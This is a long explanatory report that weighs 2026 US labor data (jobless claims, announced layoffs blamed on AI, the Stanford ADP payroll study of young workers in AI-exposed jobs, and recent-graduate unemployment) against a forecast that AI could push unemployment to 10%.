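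Job openings raise the job-finding rate only when employers fill them. Between December and October, openings rose by 18% but hires rose by about 2%. Employers may be taking longer to choose candidates, or advertising jobs they are in no hurry to fill.

### Weekly jobless claims

JOLTS figures come out about a month late. Claims for unemployment benefits come out every week, and economists use them as an early sign of layoffs. In the week to 28 November, 181,000 people filed a new claim, the fewest since May 1969, as ABC News' *US unemployment claims tumble to 181,000, lowest since 1969* (2026) reported. The labor force has more than doubled since 1969, so claims per worker are now about half what they were then.

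That week included Thanksgiving, and the economist Thomas Simons of Jefferies told the agency that seasonal adjustment around the holiday made the number "difficult to trust". But the four-week average was also low, at 194,000, and claims did not exceed 230,000 in any week of 2026. *Jobless claims fall to multidecade low* (Brown, 2026) shows the four-week average reaching 250,750 in June 2023, its highest since the start of 2022. Most of the growth in AI use has come since then, and claims have fallen.

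But claims miss many people. At 194,000 a week, they total about 840,000 a month, roughly half the layoffs that JOLTS records. Some laid-off workers find another job immediately, some do not qualify and others never apply. People who quit usually can't claim, and neither can graduates who have not yet worked.

A second weekly figure counts people still drawing benefits after their first claim. It rose by 44,000 to 1.73 million in the week to 21 November, according to *美国首次申领失业救济人数在假日周降至1960年代以来最低* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 金融界. That is a quarter of the 6.9 million unemployed. Most states stop paying after 26 weeks, so the people who have searched longest drop out of the benefit figures. Low claims are therefore good evidence that layoffs are rare, but not that jobs are easy to find.

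### A good market for people who already have jobs

Economists call this combination a low-hire, low-fire job market. The formula shows why unemployment can stay low in such a market. If s falls from 1% to 0.5% and f falls from 24% to 12%, the unemployment rate stays at 4%. Half as many people lose their jobs, but those who do take about eight months on average to find another, instead of about four.

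A lower separation rate helps someone in a secure job, but a 22-year-old without a job depends entirely on hiring and is worse off when it weakens. Newcomers are a small part of the labor force, so their longer searches add little to the national unemployment rate. In payroll research from Stanford, young workers' employment losses in AI-exposed jobs have also come mainly from weaker hiring.

Low hiring also reinforces itself, because fewer people risk quitting when jobs are hard to find, which leaves employers with fewer positions to fill. The quits rate fell from a peak of about 3% in 2022 to 2.1% in October 2026. ABC News' *US job openings rose to 7.7 million in October* (2026) reported that quits and layoffs both fell that month, and interpreted the drop in quits as a sign that workers were less sure of finding a better job.

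All of this could have happened without AI. Employers added an average of only 9,700 jobs a month in 2025, which ABC News blamed on high interest rates and uncertainty over tariffs. But hiring would also be low in the early stages of what Amodei warned about, and AI could reduce employment considerably without anyone being laid off. At a quits rate of 2.1% a month, a company that replaced nobody who quit would lose more than a fifth of its staff in a year. The same reduction would take longer in finance, where people quit less often. Such a company would add nothing to the layoff figures or to jobless claims. Any unemployment it caused would be among the people it would otherwise have hired.

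Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*, reports Goldman Sachs's finding that people who lose their jobs to AI take about five weeks longer to find a new one, with workers aged 35 and over hit hardest. That delay alone would not bring unemployment anywhere near 10%. Even if every unemployed person in the country needed five more weeks, the average search would go from about 18 weeks to 23, f would fall from 24% to just under 19%, and unemployment would settle at about 5%.

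### Layoffs that companies blame on AI

The best-known count of AI layoffs comes from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, an outplacement firm that employers pay to help laid-off workers find new jobs. Each month it adds up the job cuts US employers announced and sorts them by the reason the employer gave. It has listed AI as a separate reason since 2023.

The exchange operator CME Group warns readers to treat the report with caution. It says the report counts corporate announcements, based on mass-layoff data from state labor departments, and does not separate cuts planned for the near future from later ones. A cut enters the total when it is announced, even if the jobs will not be lost for four years.

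| 2026 | All announced cuts | Cuts blamed on AI | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | 60,620 | 15,341 | 25% |
| May | 97,006 | 38,579 | 40% |
| October | 43,994 | 1,265 | 3% |
| November | 75,321 | 20,992 | 28% |
| January to November | 692,510 | 142,393 | 21% |

Blumenfeld (2026), *Challenger Report*, gives the overall totals for October, November and the year to date. The AI figures for November and the year come from the Chinese site 中财网, in *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), which cites Challenger. The March figures come from Trading Economics' *November US Job Cuts Remain Elevated*. Employers blamed AI for 54,836 cuts in all of 2025, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report December 2025* (2026). Two thirds of the 214,218 cuts that employers have blamed on AI since 2023 came in the first eleven months of 2026.

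Total announced cuts fell by 41% from the same months of 2025. This is weak evidence either way about AI's effect on layoffs, because well over half of the drop came from government, where announced cuts fell by 92% after the mass dismissals of 2025. Technology companies announced 178,450 cuts, 16% more than a year earlier and about a quarter of the national total.

The monthly AI figures vary too much to reflect the actual pace at which employers replace people with AI, falling from 38,579 job cuts in May to very few by October. A few large announcements can account for most of a month's total, as may have happened in November. Procter & Gamble said it planned to reduce its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30% by 2030, a plan that 中财网 attributes to automation. Consumer products companies announced 16,807 cuts that month, and Ohio, where Procter & Gamble has its headquarters, had 15,790,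 up from 1,380 a year before. This plan probably accounts for most of both numbers. If Challenger classed it under AI, it would also explain most of November's jump in AI cuts, though 15,000 job losses spread over four years come to only about 300 a month. The jobs are in making and shipping goods, so few of them are likely to be the junior office jobs in Amodei's forecast.

Andy Challenger, the firm's chief revenue officer, nevertheless saw a change in November. "What is different is who is citing it", he said of AI in Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026). Consumer goods makers and insurers were now giving AI as a reason for job cuts, as technology companies had before them. Insurers announced 5,711 cuts, their highest monthly total on record.

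Goldman Sachs, which keeps its own count, found 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI from May 2023 through October 2026, or about 5,000 a month (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*). Challenger's total up to October was about 193,000, and both counted around 1,200 for October alone. The counts agree closely, but both depend on what companies choose to announce, so they would share the same errors.

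US employers lay off about 1.7 million people a month. Goldman's figure of 5,000 a month is 0.3% of that. By Challenger's count, employers blamed AI for an average of about 13,000 layoffs a month in 2026, just under 1% of the total, and for little more than 2% in May, the record month. For layoffs alone to raise unemployment to 10%, about 2.7 million more people would have to lose their jobs each month, about 200 times Challenger's average.

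### Why the counts can be too high

Companies have reasons to blame AI for layoffs even when it is not the main cause. A chief executive sounds more forward-looking saying that AI has made a thousand jobs unnecessary than saying that sales are weak or that the company hired too many people in 2021. Investors may reward the AI explanation and punish the others, and few people check which is true. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) reports a sensible test from Challenger and the labor-data firm Lightcast, which is that a company blaming AI for planned cuts should name the work that AI changes.

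Some companies are cutting jobs to pay for AI, not because AI now does the work. Global company investment in AI is set to exceed $1 trillion in 2026, and part of that money would otherwise have paid salaries. In April Andy Challenger said that the money for those roles was going to AI, whether or not AI was replacing the individual jobs. The distinction matters for Amodei's forecast because he expects AI to replace human labor, whereas cuts to pay for data centers could end when the spending slows.

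Wilkins goes further and argues that blaming these layoffs strictly on automation may be premature, because there is little evidence that AI raises productivity at work. He cites a report by the workplace analytics company ActivTrak, which found that people who use AI work 90 minutes more a day than people who don't. This is weak support for his argument, because busy people may be more likely to use AI, and a company could need fewer workers even if those who remain work longer hours.

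### Why the counts can be too low

The announced job cuts that Challenger counted in 2026 averaged 63,000 a month, less than 4% of all layoffs. No one publishes reasons for the other 96%. AI was behind 21% of the announced cuts. Applying that share to the rest would attribute more than 350,000 layoffs a month to AI, which is almost certainly far too high because technology companies make up a quarter of announced cuts but a much smaller share of all employment.

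The federal WARN Act requires employers with at least 100 workers to give 60 days' notice of plant closings and mass layoffs, but they don't have to say whether AI played a part. At the end of November, such notices covered more than 4,000 workers due to lose their jobs in December, according to *List of companies laying off employees in December* (Blake, 2026). The ice cream maker Dreyer's accounted for 2,346 of them and Comcast for 875, but these counts don't show whether automation was a cause.

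A Census Bureau survey of employers gives a rough limit on how widely AI could have directly replaced workers. It found that 25.0% of US workplaces use AI, as Lichtenberg reports from Goldman's note, and that a further 28.2% expect to within six months. The other three quarters are unlikely to have replaced anyone with it yet, though they may have lost business to competitors that use it. The share of US workers whose employer uses AI is probably well above a quarter, because large employers are more likely to use it than small ones, and use is above 60% in computing and publishing.

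The bigger omission from Goldman's 208,000 is the jobs that companies never fill. Lichtenberg lists hiring freezes, positions that are never advertised and teams that shrink as people leave. Goldman has tried to capture some of this with a model, and as of June it estimated that AI was reducing employment by a net total of about 11,000 jobs a month in the industries it affects. Over a year that is 132,000 jobs. If each meant another unemployed person, the national unemployment rate would rise by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

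Layoffs were no higher in October 2026 than in December 2025, so any increase due to AI was either too small to show in the total or offset by fewer layoffs for other reasons. But the economy is growing, and Joseph Briggs of Goldman found that companies have historically saved their automation layoffs for downturns, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*. If they do the same with AI, many employers could already be able to manage with fewer people but wait until sales fall to cut jobs.

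## Young workers in AI-exposed jobs: the Stanford payroll study

Payroll records provide the most detailed US evidence on whether AI is already making it harder to start out in office work. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) found that employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in AI-exposed occupations was 19% lower in June 2026 than if it had kept pace with employment of people the same age in less exposed occupations. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

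The 19% figure is a difference between two groups of occupations, and most of it reflects people who were never hired. It does not mean that a fifth of young office workers lost their jobs.

### Records from a fixed set of firms

ADP is the largest payroll company in the US, and its clients employ more than 26 million people, about one worker in six. The economists used its records for full-time employees under 70 at firms that appear in the data every month from January 2021 to June 2026, which gave them 3.5 to 5 million workers a month. To look further back, they also built a smaller set of firms with records since January 2018. They kept the firms fixed so that a company switching to or from ADP couldn't be mistaken for hiring or firing.

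The payroll study's main advantage is its large sample. The government's household survey reaches only 23 to 48 software developers aged 22 to 25 in a typical month, so its estimates for a group that small can jump by 20% or more from one month to the next.

The fixed set of firms leaves out start-ups and companies that closed. Employment in the sample grew by 6.3% between November 2022 and June 2026, compared with 3.1% for national payrolls. When the economists allowed firms to enter and leave the sample, employment in the ADP records fell by 3.7%, though the pattern by age and exposure stayed similar. The sample also has a larger share of large firms, manufacturers and wholesalers than the national economy, and a smaller share of shops and restaurants.

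Job titles are missing for roughly 30% of the workers. Where possible, the economists filled the gap with the same person's earlier title or, if there was none, a later one. They describe the findings as largely insensitive to this choice, but it affects the size of the decline. In their preferred version, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations fell by 12% from November 2022. It fell by 8% when they filled in nothing and by 7% when they used only earlier titles.

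### How an occupation gets an exposure score

The study's main score comes from *GPTs are GPTs*, which Tyna Eloundou and three colleagues published in *Science* in 2024. They started from O*NET, a US government database that breaks each occupation down into tasks, and had the language model GPT-4 rate every task, with human ratings as a check. Each task got one of three ratings:

- **E0, no exposure.** A language model would not halve the time the task takes without making the result worse.
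- **E1, direct exposure.** A worker with a language model could do the task at least twice as fast, and just as well.
- **E2, exposure with extra software.** The same saving would be possible, but only with additional software built around the model.

The score that the Stanford team uses, called β, counts the E2 tasks at half weight:

β = share of tasks rated E1 + 0.5 × share of tasks rated E2

An occupation with ten equally weighted tasks, of which three are E1, four are E2 and three are E0, scores 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.5. The half weight is a judgment about how much harder it is to use AI when someone has to build the software first.

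A high β does not predict job losses. The most exposed group includes chief executives, along with customer service representatives, accountants, receptionists and software developers. If AI makes accounting cheaper, clients may buy more of it, and β doesn't measure that effect. The ratings date from the early days of GPT-4, and AI has improved enormously since, so they are better for ranking occupations than for judging how much of a job AI can do today.

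The economists rank the occupations by β and divide them into five groups with the same number of occupations. *AI and Labor Market Trends* (Chandar, 2026) lists mathematicians, court reporters and proofreaders among the most exposed. The least exposed fifth includes warehouse laborers, cleaners, plumbers and home health aides. The number of workers differs widely between groups. *AI Economic Indicators* (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, 2026) puts 38.3% of the sample's employment in the most exposed fifth in November 2022 and 6.4% in the least exposed.

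β is about what AI could do. For what people actually do with it, the economists turned to the Anthropic Economic Index, which Amodei's company compiles from conversations with its model Claude. The index matches conversations to O*NET tasks, and Claude sorts them by type of use. Telling Claude to format a document and taking the result counts as automating use, and so does pasting in error messages until a program runs. Asking it to explain something, working through several drafts with it or having it check one's own work counts as complementary use. The index covers the customers of one AI company, and they may not use AI the way most workers do.

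### Where the 19% comes from

The economists found no sign of widespread job losses. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment in the sample grew by about 6% overall and by about 4% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI.

The picture changes at ages 22 to 25. Employment in the two most exposed fifths fell by about 11%, while employment in the other three fifths rose by about 10%. With November 2022 set to 1, that gives 0.89 for the exposed occupations and 1.10 for the rest:

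0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81

Employment in exposed jobs was thus 19% below the level it would have reached had it grown at the same rate as employment in less exposed jobs. Nearly half of that shortfall comes from growth in the less exposed jobs. Without that growth, the same fall in exposed employment would have produced a shortfall of 11%.

The two most exposed fifths accounted for about 57% of jobs held by workers aged 22 to 25 in November 2022. Their decline therefore reduced the age group's employment by about 6 percentage points, while growth elsewhere added back more than 4, leaving a net fall of 1.9%. Employment grew in every older age group, by as much as 11% among workers aged 35 to 40. Young workers as a whole have fallen behind, but far less than one would expect from the 19% figure.

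A second calculation compares only the most and least exposed fifths. In the firms with records since 2018, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds grew 17.9 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth than in the least exposed. At ages 26 to 30 the difference was 4.8 points, which is not statistically significant, and above 30 it was close to zero or slightly positive. In the larger set of firms with records since 2021, the difference at ages 26 to 30 was 7.4 points, which is statistically significant. The difference may therefore shrink less sharply after age 25 than the headline result suggests.

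### Why 13%, 16% and 19% are not one series

The first version of the study, in August 2025, put the gap at 13%. In November, *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) put it at 16%, and the latest figure is 19%. The first two figures come from a different method than the latest one, so the increase can't be read as the gap growing by half in a year.

The earlier method compared more and less exposed young workers within the same firm. Suppose high interest rates shrink banks while hospitals grow, and banks employ more young people in exposed jobs. A simple comparison across firms would show employment falling behind for exposed workers, even if each bank cut all its young staff by the same proportion. The within-firm estimate removes this effect because such cuts add nothing to the gap.

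The 19% figure is not adjusted in this way. By the same measure, the shortfall was already 15% in the July 2025 data, so it widened by about 4 points in eleven months. That is roughly 0.4 points a month, close to the average pace since November 2022, so the gap has grown steadily.

If it kept growing at that pace, it would reach about 36% in May 2030, when the period covered by Amodei's forecast ends. Actual employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in exposed jobs would by then be about 23% below its 2022 level. Both figures are well short of half. The study's exposed occupations don't quite match the entry-level white-collar jobs he had in mind, and the trend may not stay linear while AI is improving so fast. But for his forecast to come true, the decline would have to speed up considerably.

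The older method now gives a weaker result. In its broadest sample of firms, the within-firm decline is about 7% for the most exposed fifth and 11% for the second most exposed. The August 2025 version used stricter rules that keep only firms with many young workers. Under those rules, the decline for the most exposed fifth is now about 5%, which is less than half the original estimate and no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. The estimate for the second most exposed fifth has held up, at about 12%.

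These drops don't show that conditions have improved for young workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also changed how they match job titles to exposure scores and fill in missing titles, and they report that the within-firm estimates are sensitive to those changes. They now prefer the simpler measure because it needs no modeling choices. That is reasonable, and the arithmetic is easy to follow, but the simpler measure also gives the larger number.

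### Fewer hires rather than more departures

Employment in an age group can fall without anyone losing a job. A worker hired at 22 leaves the 22-to-25 group on her 26th birthday even if she keeps her job, so firms have to keep hiring young people to hold employment in the group steady.

Most of the decline seems to have come from slower hiring. The economists counted a hire whenever a worker appeared on a firm's payroll after being absent the month before, and a separation whenever one disappeared. Since 2022 both rates have fallen at all ages and exposure levels. Among young workers, the hiring rate fell more in the most exposed fifth of jobs than in the least exposed fifth. The separation rate fell at least as much in the most exposed fifth as in the least exposed, which is the opposite of what one would expect if firms were replacing their junior staff with AI.

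This matches the order that Axios reported, with hiring weakening first. It also fits a market where hiring is low for reasons other than AI. Exposed jobs more often require a degree, so more of the people who fill them start work at 22 or later, and a general hiring freeze would hit them harder. Brynjolfsson and colleagues raise this possibility, but they find a similar divergence at ages 18 to 21 and in jobs that don't require a degree, where people's starting ages differ less.

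Changes in pay have varied little with exposure to AI. Among people who stayed at the same firm, base salaries after inflation grew slightly more slowly in exposed jobs, but this was true at all ages, not only for young workers. Starting pay for young hires showed no clear relationship with exposure. Employers often avoid changing salaries in the short run and hire fewer people instead. The records also leave out bonuses and shares, which matter most in well-paid exposed jobs, so some changes in pay may not appear in the data.

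### Automating and complementary use

If AI is causing the decline, the decline should be worst in occupations where people use AI to do tasks outright (automating use), and the economists found that it was. They compared each occupation's employment growth with its automating use, complementary use and total use of Claude together. At ages 22 to 25, an occupation one standard deviation higher in automating use (a typical distance from the average) had employment growth about 10 percentage points lower. The difference shrank to about 4 points at ages 26 to 30 and almost to nothing above 50.

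Complementary AI use had no clear relationship with young workers' employment. Among workers aged 41 to 49, employment growth was about 2 percentage points higher where complementary use was more common. Newer usage data, which also cover companies that build Claude into their own software, gave similar results.

The age pattern is the study's best evidence about how AI might be causing the decline, since high interest rates or remote work would not obviously concentrate it in occupations where people delegate tasks to Claude. But the usage data begin in 2025, after much of the decline. A firm that had already cut junior staff for other reasons might well give their tasks to Claude, which would produce the same relationship in the data.

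The economists suggest that AI might replace young workers before experienced ones because language models are best at codified knowledge, the kind found in textbooks and written procedures, and this is most of what new graduates bring to a job. Experienced workers also have tacit knowledge, such as knowing which clients are likely to complain and which deadlines can slip. To test this explanation, the team had a small OpenAI model score 7,514 job titles for their reliance on each kind of knowledge. Employment of young workers grew more slowly in jobs that rely on codified knowledge, and employment of older workers grew faster in jobs that rely on tacit knowledge. Only the second result survived an adjustment for education, so the first may just reflect weak employment in graduate jobs generally.

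### Checks against other explanations

Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, technology firms stopped hiring after a pandemic boom, and many offices stayed partly remote, which may make it harder to train juniors. Any of these could have hurt young workers in exposed jobs without AI. The economists repeated the comparison of the most and least exposed fifths while adjusting for such differences between occupations:

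| Adjustment | Gap in employment growth at ages 22 to 25, November 2022 to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| None | −17.9 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 points |
| Whether the job can be done from home | −17.3 points |
| Share of job ads offering remote work | −15.2 points |
| Share of workers with a college degree | −9.1 points |
| Interest rates, remote job ads and degrees together | −8.0 points, not distinguishable from zero |

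Interest rates and remote work explain little of the gap in the Stanford payroll data, though a competing study of online profiles found that remote work explains much of it. The interest-rate check may miss how the 2022 increases affected software companies and banks, because its measure is based on rate changes before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods.

The check on technology is more convincing. In the larger set of firms, the gap falls from 19.3 points to 19.0 when all computer occupations are removed, and to 16.6 when technology companies are removed, so it extends well beyond programmers. The result also doesn't depend on one exposure score. Under each of five alternative scores, employment of young workers fell by 10 to 13% in the most exposed fifth.

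The decline is also steeper in states where people use Claude more. In the states with the heaviest use, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of jobs fell by about 19%. This pattern is consistent with AI being the cause, but the states that use Claude most may simply be those with large technology industries. The economists can't compare firms that adopted AI with firms that did not, because ADP removes the firms' names.

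### Education and the years before ChatGPT

Adjusting for education halves the gap. No occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35% college graduates, so comparing the most and least exposed occupations largely means comparing graduate jobs with other jobs. Anything else that has hurt young graduates since 2022, such as the schooling they missed during the pandemic, would look like an effect of AI exposure.

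But the adjustment may remove part of AI's real effect, if AI replaces graduates because it does what they learned in college. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore treat the two estimates, 18 and 9 points, as the ends of a range. They also found that among occupations where fewer than 30% of workers have degrees, employment of young workers still fell in the most exposed occupations and grew in the least exposed, which suggests that education is not the whole explanation.

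Timing is a harder problem. In the spring of 2020, people who could work from a laptop kept their jobs while restaurants and hotels closed, and young workers in exposed occupations pulled ahead by about 13 points compared with 2018 and 2019. By November 2022 they had lost about all of that gain, and they have since fallen a further 17 points behind.

On these figures, young workers in exposed jobs were falling behind about as fast in the two and a half years before ChatGPT's release as in the three and a half years after it. A chart of the gap would show no obvious bend at the release. The economists reply that if the decline were only the end of a pandemic boom, it should have stopped at the pre-boom level, but it fell below that level and continued for more than three years. This is a good argument against a simple return to normal, but it doesn't rule out other slow changes that began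 before 2022.

ChatGPT also seems too new to explain the start of the later decline, since few companies had reorganized work around it by early 2023. In a February 2026 update, the team found that with its broadest set of controls, the decline becomes statistically significant only in 2024. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab attributes the earlier declines mostly to causes other than AI. An estimate of AI's part in the 19% would therefore have to leave out some of the decline from the first year or more.

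In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, a summary of the revision, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) say they cannot yet answer "definitively" whether AI is causing these changes. They call their results descriptive patterns rather than causal estimates, but think AI may be playing a meaningful role.

### National surveys show a smaller gap

The American Community Survey, a large yearly Census Bureau survey, can be used to check whether ADP's firms are typical. In the survey, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds between 2022 and 2024 grew 2.2 percentage points less in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI than in the least exposed fifth, a gap whose margin of error includes zero. The gap in the ADP sample over the same period was 13.2 points.

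The two sources agree closely in professional services, information and finance, with a gap of 21 points in the survey and 23 in ADP's records. This agreement matters because these industries employ many of the junior office workers in Amodei's forecast. Most of the disagreement comes from education, health care and public administration, where young people in exposed jobs did about 25 points better than those in the least exposed jobs in the survey, but 7 points worse in ADP's records.

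Part of the difference between the survey's gap and ADP's comes from a problem with the survey. The Census Bureau changed its population estimates in 2024, which altered how much weight each respondent gets, and it advises against comparing totals across years. Counting respondents without weights roughly doubles the survey's gap, to 4.7 points, but that is still about a third of ADP's.

Another, more hopeful possibility is that graduates whom banks and software companies no longer hire are finding office jobs in hospitals, schools and government, which make up less of ADP's sample than of the economy. Brynjolfsson and colleagues worry about this kind of movement to employers outside their data, and advise against applying their figures to the whole economy. A Census Bureau study of government records finds a similar pattern by age and industry, which supports the direction of their findings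 but not the size.

### The dashboard since June

The lab and ADP now publish monthly updates on the Canaries Dashboard. From ChatGPT's release to April 2026, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds shrank by an average of 3.8% a year in the most exposed fifth and grew by 2.0% a year in the least exposed fifth.

In June, employment of young workers in highly exposed occupations was 4.3% lower than a year earlier, according to Richardson, ADP's chief economist, while in the least exposed occupations it was flat. Richardson reported in *Canaries Dashboard* that young workers' employment in highly exposed occupations was down 3% in July, the 34th straight month of year-over-year decline. Across all occupations, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 was down 1.3%. Among workers of all ages, employment in highly exposed occupations went from a 0.2% decline in June to 0.1% growth in July, while employment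 in the least exposed occupations grew 1.1%.

July was slightly better than June, though both months were close to the average since 2022. The lab's October update still describes the declines among young workers in exposed jobs as deepening, and it reports faint signs of the same pattern up to age 34. If that pattern strengthens, it would affect national unemployment more than another bad year for 23-year-olds, because many more workers are in their late twenties and early thirties.

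Since ChatGPT's release, young women's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations has fallen by 4.5% a year, compared with 2.5% for young men. But women's employment has also grown more slowly in the least exposed occupations, so the lab mostly attributes the difference in AI's apparent effect to the jobs women hold. About 66% of the women aged 22 to 25 in the sample worked in the two most exposed fifths in 2022, compared with 51% of the men.

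### How much unemployment the shortfall could explain

The study doesn't measure unemployment, but its figures can be used to estimate a rough upper limit on the unemployment caused by AI. The estimate assumes that the whole country matches ADP's sample, that AI caused the entire shortfall, and that everyone who would have held one of the missing jobs is now unemployed and looking for work.

Workers aged 22 to 25 had 7.4% of the jobs in the sample. Applied to the 164 million Americans in work, that is about 12 million people, and 57% of them, or 6.9 million, would be in the two most exposed fifths. Had employment in those occupations grown by 10% instead of falling by 11%, there would be more jobs, equal to 21% of 6.9 million, or about 1.45 million. In a labor force of 171 million, this gives

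1.45 ÷ 171 × 100 ≈ 0.85 percentage points

On these assumptions, unemployment in November would have been about 3.2% without AI instead of 4.0%.

The true figure is almost certainly much lower. In the American Community Survey, only about 38% of workers aged 22 to 25 are in the two most exposed fifths of occupations, and using that share instead of 57% lowers the result to just under 0.6 points. If education accounts for half of the gap, about 0.3 points remain. And many of the people who did not get an exposed job must have found another, because employment of young workers in less exposed occupations grew by 10%. Others went back to college or stopped looking.

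Even the upper limit is about a seventh of the six-percentage-point rise from 4% to 10%. If all of the roughly 6.2 million remaining exposed jobs held by workers aged 22 to 25 disappeared, and none of those workers found other work, unemployment would rise to about 7.6%. Reaching Amodei's 10% would also require losses among older workers or in less exposed occupations.

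## Recent graduates and junior hiring

Most of the 19% shortfall in the Stanford payroll data seems to come from young people whom firms never hired. The unemployment rate counts them only if they have no other work and keep applying, so it leaves out graduates who take a job that doesn't need their degree, go back to college or stop looking.

In a March 2026 paper on AI and jobs, quoted by HR Dive, Anthropic's economists warned that young workers "may exit the labor force rather than appear as unemployed". Newcomers who do look for work have no previous occupation, so a comparison of unemployment in occupations more and less exposed to AI, like McCrory's, can easily miss them.

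### Graduate unemployment and underemployment in 2026

The Federal Reserve Bank of New York tracks people aged 22 to 27 who have at least a bachelor's degree. Poleg notes in *Graduate unemployment* that the bank leaves out anyone enrolled in school, so a graduate who starts law school because she couldn't find a job isn't counted. The bank calls graduates underemployed if they work in occupations that don't usually require a degree, regardless of how many hours they work.

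Unemployment among recent graduates fell from 5.7% in the first quarter of 2026 to 5.2% in the third, the lowest rate in more than a year, while underemployment rose from 41.5% to 42.5%. The first-quarter figures come from the New York Fed's *The Labor Market for Recent College Graduates*, and the third-quarter figures come from *College graduate unemployment eases* (2026).

The two rates together imply that about 55.2 of every 100 recent graduates in the labor force had a graduate job in the first quarter and 54.5 in the third. The difference is small enough to be noise, but it means the fall in unemployment did not come from more graduates finding such jobs.

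The underemployment rate, at around 40%, has also seldom been much lower since 1990, even in good years. The bank cautions that the jobs underemployed graduates hold are not necessarily badly paid or unskilled. Some graduates use them to gain experience before moving on.

Recent graduates are too small a group to move the national unemployment rate much. Their own rate rose from 3.6% in March 2019 to 5.6% in March 2026. If, as a rough estimate, 7 or 8 million of them are in the labor force, that increase is about 150,000 people and adds less than 0.1 percentage points to the national rate.

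### A disadvantage that began in 2019

For decades, recent graduates had lower unemployment than workers overall. Olson (2026), in *New U.S. college grads now have higher unemployment than the average worker*, dates the reversal to early 2019, before the pandemic and more than three years before ChatGPT. By mid-2026, the gap was the widest since the series began in 1990.

This trend began too early for AI to have started it, which is good evidence that something else was already hurting recent graduates. But the gap between their unemployment rate and the rate for all workers was about zero in early 2019. Entrepreneur's *How Today’s Tough Job Market Could Haunt Recent Graduates for Years* puts the rates at 5.6% and 4.2% in the first quarter of 2026, a gap of 1.4 points. Nearly all of the gap has opened since early 2019, over years that include the pandemic, the rise in interest rates and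 the spread of AI. The trend's early start does not show what has made things worse since then.

New York Fed researchers attribute 64% of the rise in young graduates' unemployment since the pandemic to remote work, according to The Daily Upside. The rise was small, from an average of 3.1% among graduates under 29 in the three years before the pandemic to 3.7% from 2022 to 2025. The later average includes most of a year before ChatGPT's release and no data from 2026, so it is weak evidence about any recent effect of AI.

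The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* attributes young graduates' difficulties mainly to the low hiring rate, which has made it harder to get started in every kind of industry, including those that employ few young graduates. That breadth does suggest a general slowdown. The institute's other argument, that the AI-exposed information sector employs only 2.3% of young graduates, is weaker because accountants and customer service staff are also highly exposed and work in almost every industry.

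Young people without degrees still have higher unemployment than graduates of the same age, but the graduates' advantage has shrunk. Part of the reason may be that more of those without degrees have left the labor force. Between 2006 and 2025 their participation rate fell by 2.6 points, compared with 0.8 points for young graduates, according to Waldron, in *What's behind the decreasing college graduate unemployment advantage?*

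When young people without degrees leave the labor force, the comparison with graduates can be distorted considerably. Suppose that 800 of every 1,000 young people without degrees are in the labor force and 80 of them are unemployed, a rate of 10%. If 26 of the unemployed stop looking for work, the rate drops to about 7% although nobody has found a job. This is an extreme case, because some of those who left probably had jobs, but it shows how graduates' unemployment rate could look worse relative to that of non-graduates without graduates being any worse off.

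### Summer and autumn 2026

Larry Fink, head of the investment company BlackRock, worried that 2026 graduates might face their highest unemployment in years, even without a recession. Fairlie and Wu (2026) checked this in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, using the household survey's individual records for June, July and August on people aged 22 to 25 with a bachelor's degree and no further study.

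Unemployment among recent graduates is normally almost two percentage points higher in summer, when a new class starts looking for work, than in the rest of the year. Fairlie and Wu therefore compared the summer of 2026 with the previous four summers and found no spike. To check for an effect specific to recent graduates, they also compared the change in this group's unemployment with the changes among older graduates and among young people without degrees. They found no statistically significant difference from either group.

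Fairlie and Wu then added the "sidelined unemployed", their term for people who said they wanted a job but weren't actively looking. This raised the rate by nearly two percentage points, but again it did not increase significantly in 2026. The result makes it less likely that large numbers of new graduates had stopped looking for work and so were no longer counted as unemployed.

Two limitations make these findings less reassuring. The household survey probably includes little more than a thousand such graduates a month, so a rise of about one percentage point could go undetected. Also, a comparison with 2022 to 2025 can only detect a change that is new in 2026. The payroll study found that most of the employment decline among young workers in exposed jobs had already happened by mid-2025, so Fairlie and Wu's baseline includes it.

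*Recent college graduates just had their worst September since 2014* (Mark, 2026) repeats a more dramatic claim that circulated in October, taken from a post on X. If "worst" refers to unemployment, the claim is almost certainly false. The New York Fed's rate for July to September was the lowest in more than a year, so it was higher in the same months of 2025. September 2020 was far worse, with national unemployment at 7.8% because of the pandemic. The same headline also attributes to Amodei the claim that half of entry-level lawyers, consultants and finance professionals "will be" wiped out, which is much stronger than the "could" in his Axios forecast.

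Unemployment among all 20-to-24-year-olds was 8% in September, almost a percentage point higher than a year earlier, according to Marketplace's *What the low-hire, low-fire economy looks like for a new grad* (2026). Most people that age have no bachelor's degree, and many are students looking for part-time work, so the figure is weak evidence about junior office jobs in particular.

### What employers planned

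Employers raised their hiring plans for new graduates during the 2025–26 school year. Each year, the National Association of Colleges and Employers (NACE) asks members that recruit on campuses how many graduates they intend to hire. Its *Hiring Flat for the College Class of 2026* (2025) projected an increase of only 1.6% over the class of 2025. By April, its *Outlook Brightens for College Class of 2026 Entry-Level Hiring* (2026) projected a 5.6% increase, after what NACE's president called two years of lackluster job markets.

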